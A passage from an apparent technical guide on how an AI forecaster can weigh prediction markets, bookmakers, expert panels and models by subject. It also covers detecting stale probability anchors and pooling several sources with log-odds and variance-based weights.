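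Always predicting that a company would beat the forecast would have been almost as accurate as following the market. That rule would have been right about 74% of the time, whereas Polymarket was right only 68% of the time seven days ahead. Prices contained useful information closer to the announcement. When Polymarket favoured a miss on the last day, the company missed about 61% of the time, against 26% for the whole sample. The brokerage Wolfe Research found a weaker pattern, according to JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street*. In Wolfe's data, companies that Polymarket users expected to miss did so 44% of the time, against a historical rate of 18%.

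Gómez-Cram and colleagues also converted each Polymarket price into a forecast of earnings per share. These forecasts were about as accurate as the analysts', with a root mean square error of 0.0129 as a fraction of the share price, compared with 0.0130 for the analysts. But the analysts' forecasts were more biased, as 75% of companies beat them and only 46% beat Polymarket's. The standard explanation is that analysts keep their forecasts low to please company managers, who like to report earnings above the forecast. An AI can correct for this bias without a market by starting from a probability of about 75% that a large company will beat the analysts' forecast.

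Polymarket also reacted to news faster than analysts did. On 2 October 2025 the carmaker Tesla announced higher deliveries than analysts had expected. Within an hour, Polymarket's price for Tesla beating earnings forecasts rose from 44% to 80%, while analysts raised their forecasts later. Tesla then missed the forecasts, so the quick response may have been an overreaction. Across the sample, price rises in the last three days before an earnings announcement tended to be too large.

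### Elections

Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis of the American midterm elections of November 2026, which found that prediction markets did no better than election models for most of the race. The markets did better near election day, when the models and polls had become stale. An AI therefore has no good reason to prefer the market to a well-made model several months before an election, but it should prefer the market in the last few days.

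Other reports favored the markets but used weaker comparisons. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that markets largely outperformed late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. Polls measure support, not the probability of winning, so an election model is a fairer comparison. Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate. But most seats in Congress are safe for one party, so picking the incumbent party in every race would also have been right in most of them.

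Even a careful analysis of hundreds of races provides less evidence than hundreds of independent events would. In 2026 the Democrats won both the House and the Senate. If markets had been slightly more optimistic about Democrats everywhere, that alone would have improved their scores in most close races. The result might reverse in a year when Republicans do better than expected.

### Infectious disease

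Prediction markets did clearly worse than research teams on disease. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared Polymarket with FluSight, a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that collects flu forecasts from research teams. The comparison covered 16 weekly markets on flu hospitalisations that settled between January and May 2026. Polymarket ranked in the bottom quarter of the individual FluSight forecasts, and the FluSight ensemble, which combines those forecasts, beat Polymarket on every measure.

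A weak source can still improve a strong one if it contains different information. Dudley and Magdaleno tested this with mixtures of the form

q = α × ensemble + (1 − α) × market

and looked for the α that gave the best score. On both the Brier score and log loss, the best α was 1, so the market deserved no weight at all. A third measure gave the market 18%, but the improvement was less than 1% and could easily be chance.

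No comparable group of expert forecasts exists for measles, so the researchers compared Polymarket with a standard statistical model that extends past case counts. The model's log loss was lower in every month from January to April 2026, by about 34% on average, even though traders could see the same counts and the news.

Some of the flu prices were plainly wrong. The contracts were on cumulative hospitalisations, which cannot fall, yet traders in the first market put 7.8% of the probability on totals below the number already recorded. This dropped to 0.8% by the third market but never reached zero. An AI can correct such errors by setting the probability of impossible outcomes to zero and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum.

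The study covers one flu season, and the researchers averaged each market's score over the whole time it was open. They argue that this favoured the markets because later prices could reflect newer data. It could also have put the markets at a disadvantage if trading opened before the research teams submitted their forecasts. The measles result is harder to dismiss because the traders could have run the same simple model.

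### Sport and geopolitics

In an undergraduate thesis, *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks*, Cotti (2026) compared the prediction market Kalshi with the bookmaker DraftKings on 285 games from the 2025–26 NFL season, at three points in the week before each game. Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score, but its advantage was only marginally significant and largely disappeared when Cotti allowed for differences in how the two platforms spread out their probabilities.

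One season can't show much more than that, because by the formula above, an error is detectable in 285 evenly matched games only if the source is off by about 12 percentage points in every game. The same limit applies to Cotti's more surprising result, that both platforms became less accurate as kick-off approached. If prices moved by 3 points during the week, it would take more than 4,000 games to show whether the moves made them more or less accurate.

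Decker compared prediction markets with rival forecasts across several subjects, and the markets consistently beat every rival except sports betting. Cotti's near-tie between Kalshi and DraftKings does not show that Kalshi can match a sharp bookmaker, because DraftKings is a retail one. Until somebody compares Kalshi with a sharp bookmaker on a few thousand games, a sharp bookmaker's closing line remains the better-supported anchor for major sports.

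The best evidence for geopolitics is an experiment in which Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 Good Judgment Project volunteers to prediction markets or prediction polls (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and the organisers combine them. Over two seasons and 261 questions, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But team polls were more accurate than the markets when the organisers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the combined probability further from 50%. This advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

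The volunteers were assigned at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But the traders competed for rankings, not money, so the experiment may understate the accuracy of today's real-money markets. Decker found that prediction markets beat ViEWS, a system at Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. That does not overturn the experiment's result, because ViEWS is a statistical model and not a team of skilled forecasters.

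### Why the best source differs by subject

Quick feedback helps weather forecasters and probably helps bookmakers too. Bookmakers get thousands of results a year, while a trader in inflation contracts gets one a month and people who forecast midterm elections wait four years for the next set. The speed of feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because flu figures come out every week, but the flu markets were only a few months old, so their traders had had little time to learn.

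Accuracy also depends on who has the information. Traders and economists read the same speeches and statistics before a rate decision, which may be why their forecasts are so similar. Flu forecasting depends more on specialist models, which are built mostly by people at universities and public agencies. Some people know a company's earnings before they are announced. JBizNews reports that researchers at London Business School and Yale found Polymarket more accurate for the clients of one accounting firm, which they did not name. This raises the possibility that someone was trading on inside information.

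Knowledge improves a price only if someone finds it worthwhile to trade on it. Gómez-Cram and colleagues describe a contract on whether JPMorgan Chase would beat an earnings forecast of $4.94 a share. After trading opened, the bank said it expected to set aside $2.2 billion for credit losses. One trader realised that the contract's forecast did not include this, sold thousands of contracts, and explained the reasoning in the comments. The price fell from about 95% to 40%. The bank reported $4.63, and the trader made more than $3,500.

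Nobody did the same for flu. The FluSight forecasts are public, so a trader could have beaten the market by copying them, but only $15,000 to $25,000 changed hands in an average week. Many election markets are also small. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 87% of 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races held less than $10,000 in August.

### Whether more money makes prices more accurate

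Decker found no systematic tendency for larger markets to be more accurate. But people may bet most on the questions that are hardest to forecast, so this comparison alone is weak evidence about whether an AI should trust a market more when more money is in it.

Decker's test avoids this problem by using the lucky winnings of Polymarket traders. If two people take opposite sides of an election priced at 50%, and one also bets on New York's weather while the other bets on a basketball team, chance determines whether the weather market or the basketball market receives extra money. Such winnings did not change prices in the short run, so they did not change accuracy either.

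The result is less surprising than it sounds, because winning an election bet teaches a trader nothing about the weather. Decker acknowledges that, over a longer period, the prospect of larger profits could lead people to build better models. Jared Katz, one of the three economists who studied Kalshi's forecasts, told Angelo that he expects accuracy to improve as trading grows. For now, an AI should not treat trading volume as a measure of accuracy. It is more useful to check whether anyone with relevant knowledge could make a worthwhile profit by correcting the price.

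The table gives the best-supported anchor for each subject. The sports row also draws on Data Golf's comparison of bookmakers.

| Subject | Best-supported anchor | Runner-up | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US interest-rate decisions | Kalshi's price for each outcome | Fed funds futures | Moderate: accuracy was nearly equal, but Kalshi separates the outcomes |
| Headline inflation | Kalshi's prices | Economists' consensus, with past errors | Moderate: Kalshi's advantage was small |
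| Core inflation and unemployment | Kalshi's prices or the consensus | None: the two tied | Moderate |
| Whether a company beats its earnings forecast | Polymarket's price in the last three days | A base rate of about 75% | Weak: two months of data |
| Elections, months ahead | An election model or the market price | None: the two tied | Weak: one election |
| Elections, last few days | The market price | A recently updated election model | Weak: one election |
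| Flu | The FluSight ensemble | A good individual FluSight model | Moderate: one season, but consistent results |
| Measles | A statistical model of past cases | The market price | Weak: four months |
| Major sports | A sharp bookmaker's closing line | The price on a prediction market | Moderate against other bookmakers, weak against prediction markets |
| Geopolitics | Team forecasts, weighted by past accuracy | The market price | Moderate: a large experiment, but with play money |

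## How to detect that an anchor has gone stale

Prediction markets overtook election models in the last days of the 2026 midterm campaign, when the models and polls had become stale. A stale anchor is an outside probability that does not reflect relevant information already available. It may have been an excellent forecast when it was made, so a source's good track record does not show that its forecast is still current.

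### Old sources, old copies and changed questions

Sometimes the source itself is out of date. A bookmaker's staff may be off duty when news breaks, or an economist may revise a forecast only once a quarter. The AI then has to find a source that updates faster or adjust the number for the news.

In other cases the source is up to date but the AI has an old copy. It may remember a price from its training data, open a saved version of a page, or read last week's price in a newspaper. Fetching the current number solves this, but the AI first has to notice that its copy is old. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which summarises 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that some developers who reviewed their systems' worst forecasts found that the systems had confused dates. Some systems also mistook open questions for settled ones and gave near-certain answers.

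The date on a page is a poor guide to the age of its contents. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, recorded what four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions in September 2026. After the questions settled, they repeated the searches with date filters meant to exclude later pages. For up to 92% of the questions, the results virtually stated the outcome. One reason is that websites rewrite pages and keep the original date, as when a match preview becomes a match report. An article published today can also quote last week's price. An AI should look for the time of the price itself and record when it fetched the price.

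Exchange data can mislead in the same way. *Price Discovery at the Boundary of Contractual Decidability* (Nechepurenko, 2026) defines the age of a price as the time since the last trade. An optional setting in Kalshi's data service puts the previous price at the start of a requested period even if nobody traded then. An AI that reads this entry as a new trade will underestimate the price's age.

Even a current number can be for a different question from the one being forecast. Suppose a survey in January puts the chance of a recession "in the next 12 months" at 30%. If someone asks in July about the next 12 months, half of the survey's period has passed, and the survey doesn't cover the following spring. Exchanges also change their rules. After Polymarket changed how it settled the five-minute Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied, the way prices moved in the last seconds of earlier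 contracts became a poor guide to later ones.

The prices of two contracts that were good substitutes can also diverge. *Prediction markets are the real winners of the World Cup* (Armani, 2026) describes two contracts that Kalshi and Polymarket each offered on every knockout match at the 2026 football World Cup. One settled on the score after 90 minutes and stoppage time, and the other on the overall winner. If two evenly matched teams are level in the 89th minute, the price of a win for either is close to zero on the first contract and about 50% on the second.

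### The cost of a ten-day-old price

The AI benchmark ForecastBench can be used to measure how much accuracy an anchor loses as it ages, because it records two prices for each market question. The freeze value, which forecasters see, is the price on the day the organisers built the question set. The other is the price ten days later, when the forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the two on 3,175 settled questions. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the freeze value 0.0843, about 10% worse.

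The gap of 0.0076 equals the average squared change in price if the newer prices were calibrated and reflected all the information in the older ones. Its square root is 0.087, so the prices moved by roughly 9 percentage points over the ten days.

That figure is an average over very different questions. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and most of those prices probably hardly moved. Using an old price hurts accuracy much more after important news. If a market goes from 50% to 90% and the 90% is right, someone still using the 50% can expect to score 0.25 instead of 0.09, a loss of 0.16, which is 21 times the average.

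### Fast and slow prices in the 2024 election

Prices at some venues reflect news much sooner than prices at others. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) tracked the probability of a Trump victory at nine venues in 2024, at five-minute intervals. Three were exchanges: Polymarket, Kalshi and Betfair, a British exchange where customers bet against each other. The other six were bookmakers. Data for one bookmaker, Pinnacle, began only in July, and Kalshi opened its contract in October.

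Betfair's price changed in 5.4% of the intervals, Polymarket's in 1.1% and the bookmakers' in 0.1% to 0.4%. At those rates, Betfair's price changed about 16 times a day and Polymarket's about three times, while the slowest bookmaker, Everygame, went several days between changes. The bookmakers' odds came from periodic snapshots, so some brief changes may be missing.

Aktuğ and Torul then estimated each venue's information share. Their method assumes that all prices follow one underlying probability but that each price temporarily deviates from it. A venue's information share is the proportion of lasting changes in that probability that the model traces to the venue's own price moves. A venue that only copies others should have a share near zero.

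| Venue | Type | Intervals with a price change | Information share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Prediction market | 1.1% | 47.5% |
| Betfair | Betting exchange | 5.4% | 37.1% |
| BetOnline | Sharp bookmaker | 0.4% | 11.0% |
| Bovada | Sharp bookmaker | 0.2% | 5.9% |
| Unibet | Retail bookmaker | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| William Hill | Retail bookmaker | 0.2% | 2.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each is the midpoint of a range. The model produces ranges because it cannot identify which venue led when two moved in the same interval. Over the last month of the campaign, with Kalshi included, Polymarket's share was 44%, Kalshi's 41% and Betfair's 6%.

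The table leaves out Everygame because its stale odds distorted the results. When Aktuğ and Torul included it, the model gave it a share of 21%, even though its price changed in only 0.1% of intervals. In the two weeks around the July attempt to assassinate Trump, its share was 51%, although it changed its price only twice. The model squares price changes, so a venue that moves five points in one-point steps contributes 5 × 1² = 5, while a venue that catches up later in a single five-point jump contributes 5² = 25. As a result, the model counted Everygame's late corrections as new information.

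Without Everygame, Polymarket's share rose from 43% to 47.5% and Betfair's from 28% to 37%. Aktuğ and Torul also ran the model with Everygame included, but only on intervals in which both Polymarket and Betfair had moved within the previous two hours. This left about a fifth of the data, and Polymarket's share was 40%, close to the original 43%. The check is only partial, since a bookmaker's odds could still have been days old in those intervals.

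The exact shares are unreliable. In the version with seven venues, the 90% confidence interval for Polymarket's share ran from 2% to 84%. In a simulation where every venue contributed equally but updated only as often as it does in reality, Everygame's estimated share rose by 15 percentage points and Betfair's by 48. Differences in update frequency alone could therefore give an exchange a large apparent lead.

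In a simpler count, the exchanges also usually moved first. On 45 occasions, prices at several venues jumped within half an hour of each other. Polymarket moved first in 49% of these cases, Betfair in 33% and BetOnline in 18%, while no retail bookmaker did. When Trump was attacked on a Saturday evening, the exchanges reacted immediately, but bookmakers' odds didn't move until staff changed them.

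Aktuğ and Torul attribute Polymarket's speed to an automated pricing formula, but this is doubtful because, according to Gebele and Matthes, Polymarket has used an ordinary order book since 2022. Its lead mattered only over short periods. When Aktuğ and Torul used hourly prices, Polymarket's share fell to 12% and Betfair's rose to 43%. An AI that looks up a price once a day can use either exchange.

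### Why economists' averages lag behind the news

In sticky-information models, forecasters update only now and then because gathering and analysing information takes effort. Suppose a fraction λ of a panel keeps its old forecast each quarter, and the rest switch to the best available forecast, E. If F is the panel's average now and F₀ was its average last quarter, then

F = (1 − λ)E + λF₀.

Rearranging gives

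E − F = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (F − F₀).

If a panel's average forecast has just risen, it has probably not risen enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, tested this by comparing the errors in panels' average forecasts with the latest revisions to those forecasts. For US inflation, the average error was about 1.2 times the revision, in the same direction. This implies that about 54% of forecasters don't update in a given quarter (λ ≈ 0.54), so each updates every six to seven months on average.

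If a quarterly consensus for inflation has gone from 2.4% to 2.6%, the formula gives an estimate of 2.6 + 1.2 × 0.2, or about 2.8%, for a fully updated consensus. An AI should apply only part of this correction, because the estimate of 1.2 is imprecise. The same pattern would appear, and the same correction would apply, if every economist updated every quarter but moved cautiously because the data were noisy.

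The panel's average can lag even though, as Broer and Kohlhas found, individual forecasters revise too far. The economists who revise may overreact to private information while much of the panel has not reacted at all. An AI should therefore discount a large revision by one economist, but when the panel's average moves, it should expect a further move in the same direction.

Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, observed the delays directly. They followed about 100 economists a year in Bloomberg's survey from 2010 to 2019 as they forecast the current year's inflation. A new inflation figure came out every month, but the economists changed only about 43% of their forecasts in a given month. The average revision was a quarter of a percentage point. Revisions even became rarer towards the end of the year, when most of the data were in.

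An economist's forecast that had just changed had a 50% chance of changing again the next month. After six months without a change, the chance was below 30%. Some of this decline may reflect differences between economists, because the oldest forecasts belong mostly to those who seldom revise. Baley and Turén argue that the chance falls because forecasters dislike changing their published numbers and want to stay near the consensus. An economist may therefore have changed their mind without updating the published forecast.

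Bloomberg shows its customers when each economist last revised their forecast, so an AI with access can drop forecasts made before the latest inflation figure. But if it drops too many, too few remain for their individual errors to cancel out. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) examines this trade-off. Metaculus keeps all its users' forecasts but gives recent ones more weight, according to its FAQ.

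### Comparing the price's date with the news

The AI should start with the quickest test, which is to compare the time of the anchor's last change with the time of the latest relevant news. If the news is more recent, the AI should treat the anchor as stale until it finds a newer number or makes its own adjustment. Kalshi's 8 November price for the Federal Reserve's December decision failed this test two days later, when new inflation figures came out.

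An unchanged price is not stale if nothing has happened. Armani reports that Polymarket's price for Spain to win the World Cup stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% for 161 days before the tournament. No World Cup matches took place in that time, so there was little reason for the price to move. Once the matches began, it fell as low as 10.2% and reached 74.3% before the final. A forecaster may also review a question and decide that the old number is still right. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a feature that lets users record this. The date of the last reaffirmation is then a better measure of age than the date of the last change.

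The AI should count only news that is newer than the anchor. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) provides test environments for AI forecasters and uses a similar rule, under which evidence counts as new only if its date falls between one forecast and the next. If an AI discovers on Friday a report that appeared on Monday, it should not use the report to adjust an active market's price from Thursday, because traders had already had three days to read it.

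Finding no news is weaker evidence about whether an anchor is stale than finding some, because a search can miss relevant news. In cases where AI models' forecasts were much worse than the market's, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. The four search services in their study also returned largely different pages for the same question. An AI should search with more than one service before concluding that a price that has barely moved is up to date.

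### Spreads, trading and faster venues

If the dates don't settle the matter, the order book is the next place to check. When the last trade came before the news but the best bid and offer have moved since, the midpoint between them is current and the last price is stale. If nobody has changed a bid or offer either, traders may not be following the market at all.

In *OpenMarket* (2026), a dataset that matches Polymarket prices with those on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, busy contracts had a median spread of 1 cent, and 99% of spreads were 3 cents or less. If a contract's spread widens from its usual 1 cent to 8 cents, this suggests that traders have withdrawn their offers, perhaps because they are unsure what the news means, but a spread of 8 cents is no sign of a change on a contract that always has one that wide. Volume should also be compared with the contract's own past. Trading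 in the contract on Spain averaged about $30,000 a day before the tournament and 27 times as much during it.

Some contracts close before the decisive evidence appears. Nechepurenko points out that their last prices cannot reflect that evidence, so the lack of later trades is not evidence of what traders think. An AI should treat such a price as a forecast made when the contract closed.

Developers should probably compute these measures for the AI instead of giving it a raw price history. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI agent that could look up the previous 60 days of prices on Polymarket and Manifold. Its developers hoped the price history would help the agent decide how far to trust the market, but it seemed to add nothing to ordinary web search. They suspect that the model did not know how to interpret the data.

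The AI can then compare the anchor with the current price at a venue that usually reacts sooner. The best venue for this depends on the subject. *Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) cites research that found Polymarket's prices lead in politics and entertainment, while Kalshi's lead in sport. For a retail bookmaker's odds, the obvious comparison is a sharp bookmaker's current line.

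A gap between two venues' prices is a warning only if it is larger than usual. Kalshi's price for Spain averaged 1.21 percentage points above Polymarket's over 200 days, and few people could trade on both exchanges to close the gap. In Armani's analysis of four World Cup matches, the two exchanges' prices were within 2 points in 97% of minutes. Gaps above 5 points appeared in 0.8% of minutes, always when prices were moving suddenly. A gap of that size during a match therefore suggests that one price is a little behind.

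The venues in the election study were much further apart, by an average of 6.2 points. Part of this gap was the bookmakers' margin, which Aktuğ and Torul did not remove. An AI should remove the margin before comparing venues, and check that both contracts settle the same way.

### Questions with a deadline

An old probability for a question such as "Will the two countries sign a treaty by 31 December?" can be too high even if the AI finds no new articles, because each day without a treaty leaves less time to sign one.

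The simplest model assumes a constant hazard, which means that the event is equally likely to happen on any day if it has not happened already. If the original probability was p and a fraction r of the period remains, the new probability is

1 − (1 − p)ʳ.

Suppose the anchor gave an event a 40% chance of happening within a period, and half the period has passed without it. The chance of getting through the whole period without the event was 60%, so the chance of getting through half of it was √0.6, or 77.5%. The probability of the event in the remaining half is therefore 22.5%. With a tenth of the period left, it would be 5%.

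Halving the 40% would have given 20%, which is close, but halving is inaccurate for likely events. An 80% chance becomes 55% at the halfway point, while halving would give 40%.

The assumption of a constant hazard is often wrong. If a court has announced that it will rule in the final week, the probability should not fall before then. Negotiators often leave agreements until the last moment. If three-quarters of the total hazard in the treaty example lies in the second half of the period, the AI should use r = 0.75, which gives 32%.

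Silence can also lower the probability by more than the formula implies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the two governments are negotiating in secret. A treaty by the deadline is 80% likely if they are and impossible if they are not, so the original probability is again 40%. By Bayes' rule, silence up to the halfway point lowers the probability that they are negotiating from 50% to 31%, and the chance of a treaty falls to 17%.

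The same reasoning can reveal a stale market price. If a contract on an unscheduled event stood at 40% at the start of the year and still stands at 40% in July, the price is justified only if traders have seen something that made the event more likely. If the AI can't find any such evidence, the price is probably out of date.

### A running check of recent errors

When a source publishes many forecasts on similar questions, an AI can watch for a rise in its errors. A standard tool is the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for monitoring factory output. For each settled question, let d be the source's squared error minus that of a reference forecast on the same question. The AI keeps a running total,

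new S = max(0, old S + d − k),

and investigates when S passes a threshold h. The allowance k stops small, harmless differences from building up, and the floor at zero stops a long good record from hiding a recent failure.

Suppose a weather website has frozen and shows a 20% chance of rain every day. The national weather service gives 10%, 70% and 80% on three successive days, and it rains on the second and third. The website's squared error exceeds the service's by 0.03, 0.55 and 0.60. With k = 0.05 and h = 1, the total is 0 after the first day, 0.50 after the second and 1.05 after the third, which exceeds h and sets off the alarm.

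The AI needs a reference because, if it tracked only the website's own errors, it would mistake a run of surprising weather for a fault in the website. It should choose k and h by replaying the website's past record and checking how often they would have caused a false alarm.

The check can detect within days that a page has stopped updating, but it can't detect a slight delay. Detecting an error of 5 percentage points takes well over a thousand questions, so the method suits weather and sport but is useless for presidential elections. *Kairosis* (2024) uses a related idea, Bayesian change-point detection, to combine forecasts that people made at different times.

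### Prices that move too much or too little

The history of a price can show whether the price responds properly to news, even if nobody knows what the right price would have been. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p) and its movement as the sum of its squared changes over time. They prove that for someone who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct starting point, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left at settlement, so the expected total movement equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

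They illustrate this with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, as the theorem requires.

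Too much movement means a forecaster keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than there should have been among more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On Betfair's sports markets, movement and the reduction in uncertainty were almost equal once they had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Removing this noise matters because trades that alternate between a bid of 28 cents and an offer of 32 add movement without any news. An AI should run the test on the midpoints between bid and offer, sampled perhaps once a day.

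Too little movement is the sign of slow updating. If a price climbs from 50% to 100% in five equal steps, its total movement (the sum of squared changes) is 5 × 0.1² = 0.05, although uncertainty has fallen by 0.25. If many of a source's prices move steadily towards the outcome like this, the AI should expect the next change to be in the same direction as the last.

The test cannot detect a frozen price. Suppose a contract stays at 40% and then jumps to 0% or 100% at settlement. Its movement is 0.16 or 0.36, and if the 40% was calibrated, the average is 0.24, exactly the starting uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin also show that a single series with little movement cannot prove that someone updates badly, because there may have been no news, although a single series with a lot of movement can. For example, a total movement above 2.69 would be very unusual for a Bayesian who starts at 50%. For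 collections of prices, they advise using the test only when the total movement is at least 3, which takes about 12 contracts that start at 50% or about 33 that start at 10%.

### How quickly an anchor loses its value

If an AI cannot find a newer number, it can sometimes update the part of the old one that has changed. For example, an economist's forecast of this year's inflation may include months for which official figures are now out. The AI can use the official figures for those months and keep the forecast for the rest.

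*When Is Fresh AI Stock Analysis Worth It?* (Ramdowar, 2026) reports results from a company that uses AI to forecast share prices. When the system reused its price targets three months later, the average error over the next 90 days was 15.26 percentage points. Applying the old predicted growth rate to the current share price cut the error to 13.55 points, almost as low as the 13.51 points for a new analysis. Ramdowar works for the company, and share prices are an unusually favourable case for this method because the current price already reflects most of the news.

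An AI that can't repair a stale anchor should give it less weight. Statisticians weight an estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Suppose an anchor's error has a variance of 0.04 in log odds when fresh, and the variance grows by 0.01 a day. After ten days the variance is 0.14, and the precision has fallen from 25 to about 7.1, a drop of about 71%. For a probability near 50%, the typical error has grown from about 5 percentage points to about 9.

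An anchor that was imprecise to begin with loses a smaller share of its precision as it ages. If its variance starts at 0.20, it rises to 0.30 after ten days, and the anchor keeps 67% of its precision. After 30 days it keeps 40%, while the anchor whose variance started at 0.04 keeps only 12%.

An AI can estimate how much an anchor's variance grows each day from the price histories of similar contracts, by averaging the squared daily changes in log odds. If it knows when scheduled news is due, it should assign more of the growth to those days. Suppose that nine quiet days add 0.002 each and the day of an inflation release adds 0.082, for the same total of 0.10 as ten days at 0.01. The day before the release, the anchor still has 69% of its original precision, and a day later it has 29%.

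## Combining several sources into one probability

An AI may find several usable anchors for one question, such as a bookmaker's odds, a market price and an expert survey. It should correct each one separately before combining them, for example by removing the overround from the odds. A simple average of the corrected numbers is often hard to beat. It performs poorly mainly when one source is much worse than the others, when several sources copy each other, or when each source reflects information that the others don't.

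### Treating each number as evidence

The decision theorist Peter Morris argued in 1974 that someone who consults an expert should treat the expert's probability as data, like the result of an experiment. *Learning from Experts* (2008) explains that this requires judging how likely the expert would be to give that number if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it were not. A competent expert's answers differ greatly between the two cases, so they justify a large change in one's own probability, while an incompetent expert's answers justify almost none. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) calls a person who updates this way a supra-Bayesian.

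Simon French and Dennis Lindley developed versions in which experts' log odds follow a normal curve, according to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012). In a simple case, a source's log odds x average m when the event happens and −m when it doesn't, with variance s² in both cases. For an AI that starts at 50%, Bayes' rule then gives

new log odds = (2m/s²) × x.

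The multiplier 2m/s² is a recalibration slope. If m is 1 and s² is 2, the slope is 1 and the AI can use the source's probability unchanged. If m is still 1 but s² is 4, the slope is 0.5, and the AI should read a forecast of 73% as 62%.

To combine two sources, the AI also needs to know how much of their information is the same. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each correctly puts the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3, but if they watched different flips, it is 4/5. Both forecasters report 2/3 in either case, so no formula can give the right answer without an assumption about how much their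 information overlaps.

When calibrated sources have entirely separate evidence, the AI can add up their log odds, as long as it counts the base rate only once. For N sources with log odds x₁ to x_N and a base rate with log odds x₀,

new log odds = x₁ + … + x_N − (N − 1)x₀.

In the coin example x₀ is zero and each report is ln 2, so the total is ln 4, which is 4/5.

A full model of ten sources would need ten error variances and 45 correlations. An AI rarely has enough data to estimate them, so it usually has to average the sources instead.

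### Averaging probabilities or log odds

The linear pool, which the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed in 1961, is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N, with weights that add up to 1.

The logarithmic pool averages the log odds instead:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N.

With equal weights, forecasts of 60% and 96% give 78% in the linear pool and 86% in the logarithmic pool.

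The linear pool keeps probabilities consistent across outcomes. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a proof that it is the only pooling rule that both keeps any probability the sources all share and bases its probability for an event only on the sources' probabilities for that event. The logarithmic pool can fail on both counts when there are more than two outcomes. For example, two sources both give the home team a 50% chance of winning a football match, but one gives the draw and the away win 25% each, while the other gives them 45% and 5%. Pooling all three outcomes logarithmically gives the home win 52.8%, although both sources gave it 50%.

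The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than the linear pool because its result is the same whether the AI updates before or after pooling. Suppose the AI learns something with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 that neither the 60% source nor the 96% source reflected. The logarithmic pool gives 60% in either order. The linear pool gives 56% if the AI updates each source's probability first and 47% if it pools first.

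Very small probabilities have a large effect in the logarithmic pool. If one source gives 0.1% and another 50%, the logarithmic pool produces 3%, while the linear pool produces 25%. If any source gives exactly zero, the logarithmic pool also gives zero. An AI should therefore check any extreme number before using it in a logarithmic pool.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated, because pooling spreads the probability out too much. The extra spread helps when the sources are overconfident, as economists' long-range forecasts tend to be.

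The choice of averaging method matters little when the forecasts are close together. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the investment firm Bridgewater that makes ten separate AI forecasts for each question. On a set of ForecastBench questions, the mean of the ten had a Brier score of 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a single forecast 0.1182. A reasonable default is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no question and the linear pool for a distribution over several outcomes.

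### Weights from past errors

John Bates and Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that forecasters weight each source by the inverse of its error variance. If vᵢ is the variance of source i's errors, then

wᵢ = (1/vᵢ) / (1/v₁ + … + 1/v_N).

If two sources have error variances of 0.04 and 0.16, weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives them weights of 80% and 20%. When the errors are independent and average zero, these weights minimize the error variance of the combined forecast.

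When the errors are correlated, the best weight for the first of two sources is

w₁ = (v₂ − c)/(v₁ + v₂ − 2c),

where c is the covariance, the correlation times the two standard deviations. In the same example, a correlation of 0.5 makes c equal to 0.04 and gives the worse source no weight at all. A correlation of 0.8 gives it −33%. A negative weight can make sense in theory, but a modest mistake about the correlation would change the answer drastically. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, report that large comparisons found weights that ignored correlations more successful than weights that tried to use them.

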